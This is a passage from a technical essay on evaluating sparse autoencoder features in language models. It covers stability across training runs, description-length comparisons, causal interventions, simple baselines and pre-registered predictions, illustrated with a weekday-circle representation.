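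Only 42% of latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another finds.

Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the latents were more stable than TopK SAEs. But TopK did best among the architectures Korznikov and colleagues tested on planted data, so doing well on one check does not predict doing well on the other. Paulo and Belrose also caution that all the SAEs in Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so latents in neighbouring layers may match partly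 for that reason.

Changing the dictionary size is a stricter test. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They took SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If a latent had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE, adding it usually lowered the reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding latents that did have a close match usually raised the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

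The team then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in those directions. It divided a latent for Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

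This is good evidence that many latents share parts, but the second SAE could only describe them as sums of directions, so it does not show that the network builds its representation of Einstein by addition. It also does not rule out that a different training setup would find more stable units. Peng and colleagues reply that many common latents persist across sizes, and that some splitting comes from allowing too few active latents. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

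When two SAEs learn different latents, the difference can be evidence about the right functional form. Suppose each SAE covers the weekday circle with three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the first and at 60, 180 and 300 degrees in the second. The nearest pairs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared. Yet both sets of directions span the same plane.

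Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found this pattern on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). The latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Together, though, they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs. In a synthetic model, SAEs recovered the right subspace but divided it into different latents on each run.

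A researcher whose latents change between runs should compare the subspaces that groups of latents span across runs. If the subspaces agree, a block is a better candidate than separate directions. If the subspaces also differ, it is safer to train for longer, use a smaller dictionary, or interpret only the latents that reappear.

Agreement between runs does not show that a form is correct. Principal components are the same on every run over the same data, unless two have equal variance, but this does not prove that they are the network's features. A penalty can also push every run towards the same wrong answer.

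### Description length

Comparing two stable forms by reconstruction error is often unfair. Fel and colleagues point out that an SAE may combine any of its latents, while a block-sparse featurizer has to use whole blocks, so the SAE has more freedom with the same budget. They instead compare the forms by description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the activations with a chosen error. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then, for each token, the active parts and their values.

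In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) proposed this measure for SAEs because optimising for sparsity alone favours extremely wide dictionaries. One active latent per token is very sparse, but if the dictionary has a million latents, identifying the active one takes 20 bits, and sending the dictionary itself takes many more. When they trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, the description was shortest when latents represented pieces of a pen stroke, rather than memorised digits or very small fragments.

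For the weekday circle, suppose that activations have 768 dimensions and that every number in the dictionary takes 8 bits. Seven directions take 7 × 768 × 8 = 43,008 bits. A two-dimensional block takes 12,288, which saves 30,720. The cost per token depends on how the sender encodes the day, with n as the number of tokens that mention one:

| What the sender transmits for each token | Seven directions | One block | Shorter form |
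|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the direction, or two 8-bit coordinates | 43,008 + 2.8n | 12,288 + 16n | Block, below about 2,330 tokens |
| Name of the direction, or one of seven listed angles | 43,008 + 2.8n | 12,344 + 2.8n | Block, always |
| A point between two days: a pair of neighbours and two 8-bit weights, or two 8-bit coordinates | 43,008 + 18.8n | 12,288 + 16n | Block, always |

Choosing one of seven options takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. In the first row, the block therefore uses 13.2 bits more for each token, and it loses its initial advantage after about 2,330 tokens. With a million tokens, the smaller dictionary saves only 0.03 bits per token. The second row removes the extra bits per token by listing the seven angles once, which takes another 56 bits. The network is the same in both rows, so the result of the comparison depends on the coding scheme.

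The third row applies if the model also represents times such as late on Monday night. Describing such a time with the seven directions means specifying a pair of directions and a weight for each, which takes more information per token than giving the block's coordinates.

Deciding first how much error to allow removes part of the arbitrariness. Eight bits per coordinate is more precise than most purposes require. With four bits each, the average squared error would be only about 0.003, and the break-even point in the first row would rise to about 5,920 tokens. A researcher could set the allowed error using Fel and colleagues' rounding tests, which measured how coarse an activation can be before a model's performance drops.

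If the rival form is shorter under every reasonable code, the researcher should adopt it or change the size of the parts. If the ranking depends on the code, the data are not enough to choose between the forms, and it makes sense to collect inputs on which they differ more. The best size can also depend on settings other than the network itself. In Fel and colleagues' vision model, the preferred block size fell as the dictionary widened.

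A short description still might not match anything the network uses, since it may summarise structure that later layers ignore.

### Interventions with predicted effects

Only an intervention can show whether later layers respond to a part in the way its description implies. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers usually find latents through observed correlations with some behaviour, but then use them to intervene. If a latent for Paris and another for capital cities are nearly always active together, both correlate with the answer "France", even if only one affects it.

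The paper uses the correlation to make a testable prediction. The researcher fits a regression of the model's output on the latent's activity over ordinary prompts, then uses the slope to calculate how much a given edit should change the output. If the slope is 0.5 and the edit raises the latent by 4, the output should rise by 2. The prediction may be wrong because an edit can change the activations in ways that ordinary prompts never do.

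Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how far a latent's effect depends on context. They used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they removed it in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If the latent acted like a simple control, these changes would all point in the same direction. The table covers latents that other researchers' methods had selected for changing which country the model assigns to a city, provided they were active in at least eight contexts:

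| SAE | Latents tested | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

The team also selected latents that were active in nearly every prompt for tasks such as copying a word or following a made-up rule. Removing some sets of these latents clearly reduced accuracy. On one task, removing nine TopK latents together lowered it from 100% to 18.4%, while removing equally active sets chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. Yet only three of the 239 latents selected across all tasks and SAEs had a consistent direction.

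A latent can have inconsistent effects on the output and still be useful and well described. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. But a researcher who expects a latent to push the output in one direction will usually be wrong, so a useful prediction has to say what should happen in each context. Hoang and colleagues measured consistency but didn't test predictions made beforehand, so more detailed predictions might do much better. Many latents also fitted none of their categories, including 4,760 of the 7,715 in the ReLU SAE.

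*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) predicts, before any intervention, how steady a latent's effect will be and how much it will disturb other latents. It bases these predictions on properties such as the latent's dictionary direction and which other latents are active with it. In cross-validation, the predictions ranked latents better than activation frequency or strength alone did. The study then tests the ranking on unseen latents in new contexts.

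To test two forms against each other, a researcher needs predictions that differ. Seven directions and one block can rebuild identical activations, and editing those activations has the same result whichever form describes them. The forms make different predictions only when each comes with a claim about how later layers read the activation. Suppose the seven-direction hypothesis includes the detectors described earlier, each of which computes ReLU(2.66 × dot product − 1.66). If the researcher halves the weekday part of the activation, even the correct detector returns 0, since 2.66 × 0.5 is less than 1.66, and the model should lose the information about the day. If later layers read only the angle, halving it should not change the day. Engels and colleagues' experiment with points off the circle favours the angle in Mistral, though not conclusively.

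A missing effect does not always count against the functional form, because the test may be faulty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small network with known features in which the latent that matched one feature pointed in the opposite direction. Increasing that latent pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU cut it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0. According to the paper, a dictionary direction can also match the true feature perfectly even if the encoder never activates it when the feature is present. Interventions are therefore still needed when a method succeeds on planted data.

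If the effect is real but varies between contexts, the researcher can replace the single direction with a subspace or make the prediction depend on the context. If removing the part changes many unrelated outputs, the part probably combines several features. Successful edits also need to be compared with a null model. SAEs with a random dictionary scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, so a score of 0.6 is no evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own directions.

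### Held-out tasks and simple baselines

The last check is whether the chosen form helps with a task that played no part in choosing it. The comparison should include the simplest method that could do the same job. For detecting a concept, that method is a classifier on the original activations, which SAE latents did not beat in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. For changing a model's behaviour, it is often a prompt. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the negative results on steering and claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It treats an SAE as a large set of classifiers without labels, and distinguishes the encoder, which detects a concept, from the decoder, which produces one. A latent may be good at only one of these, so a detection test does not show how well it steers.

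A random dictionary of the same size is another necessary baseline. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the single best latent could identify concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text. At one level of sparsity, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and one with a fixed random dictionary both scored 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. Chance matches in a large dictionary raise both scores.

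The benchmark may also be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests benchmarks with SAEs whose quality is known. Its synthetic data has about 16,000 features, and a perfect oracle reports exactly when the first 4,096 of them are active. The controls at the other extreme are SAEs with random weights and one whose dictionary directions are in the wrong order. A benchmark that fails to rank the oracle above these controls cannot help researchers choose between two forms that differ much less.

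If a form passes the earlier checks but loses to a simple baseline on a task, it may still describe the network correctly. The researcher should drop the claim that the form is useful for that task, and either use the baseline or find a task where the form's structure matters. For example, a block has little advantage for detecting the word "Tuesday", but it may help with questions about the time between days. Beating the baseline is equally limited as evidence about the network, because a good classifier can use information that the network ignores.

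### A record to write before fitting

All six checks allow some choice about thresholds, codes and baselines, and a researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a version that the preferred form passes. It therefore helps to write down three things before fitting, along with any forms already tried. For the weekdays, the record might read:

- **Assumed form:** One two-dimensional block represents the day, and later layers read its angle.
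- **Rival form:** Seven directions represent the days, and later layers read each one through a detector with a threshold.
- **Result that would count against the choice:** On prompts that the model normally answers correctly, halving the weekday part of the activation changes the answer more than half the time, while halving the activation's part in a random plane rarely does.
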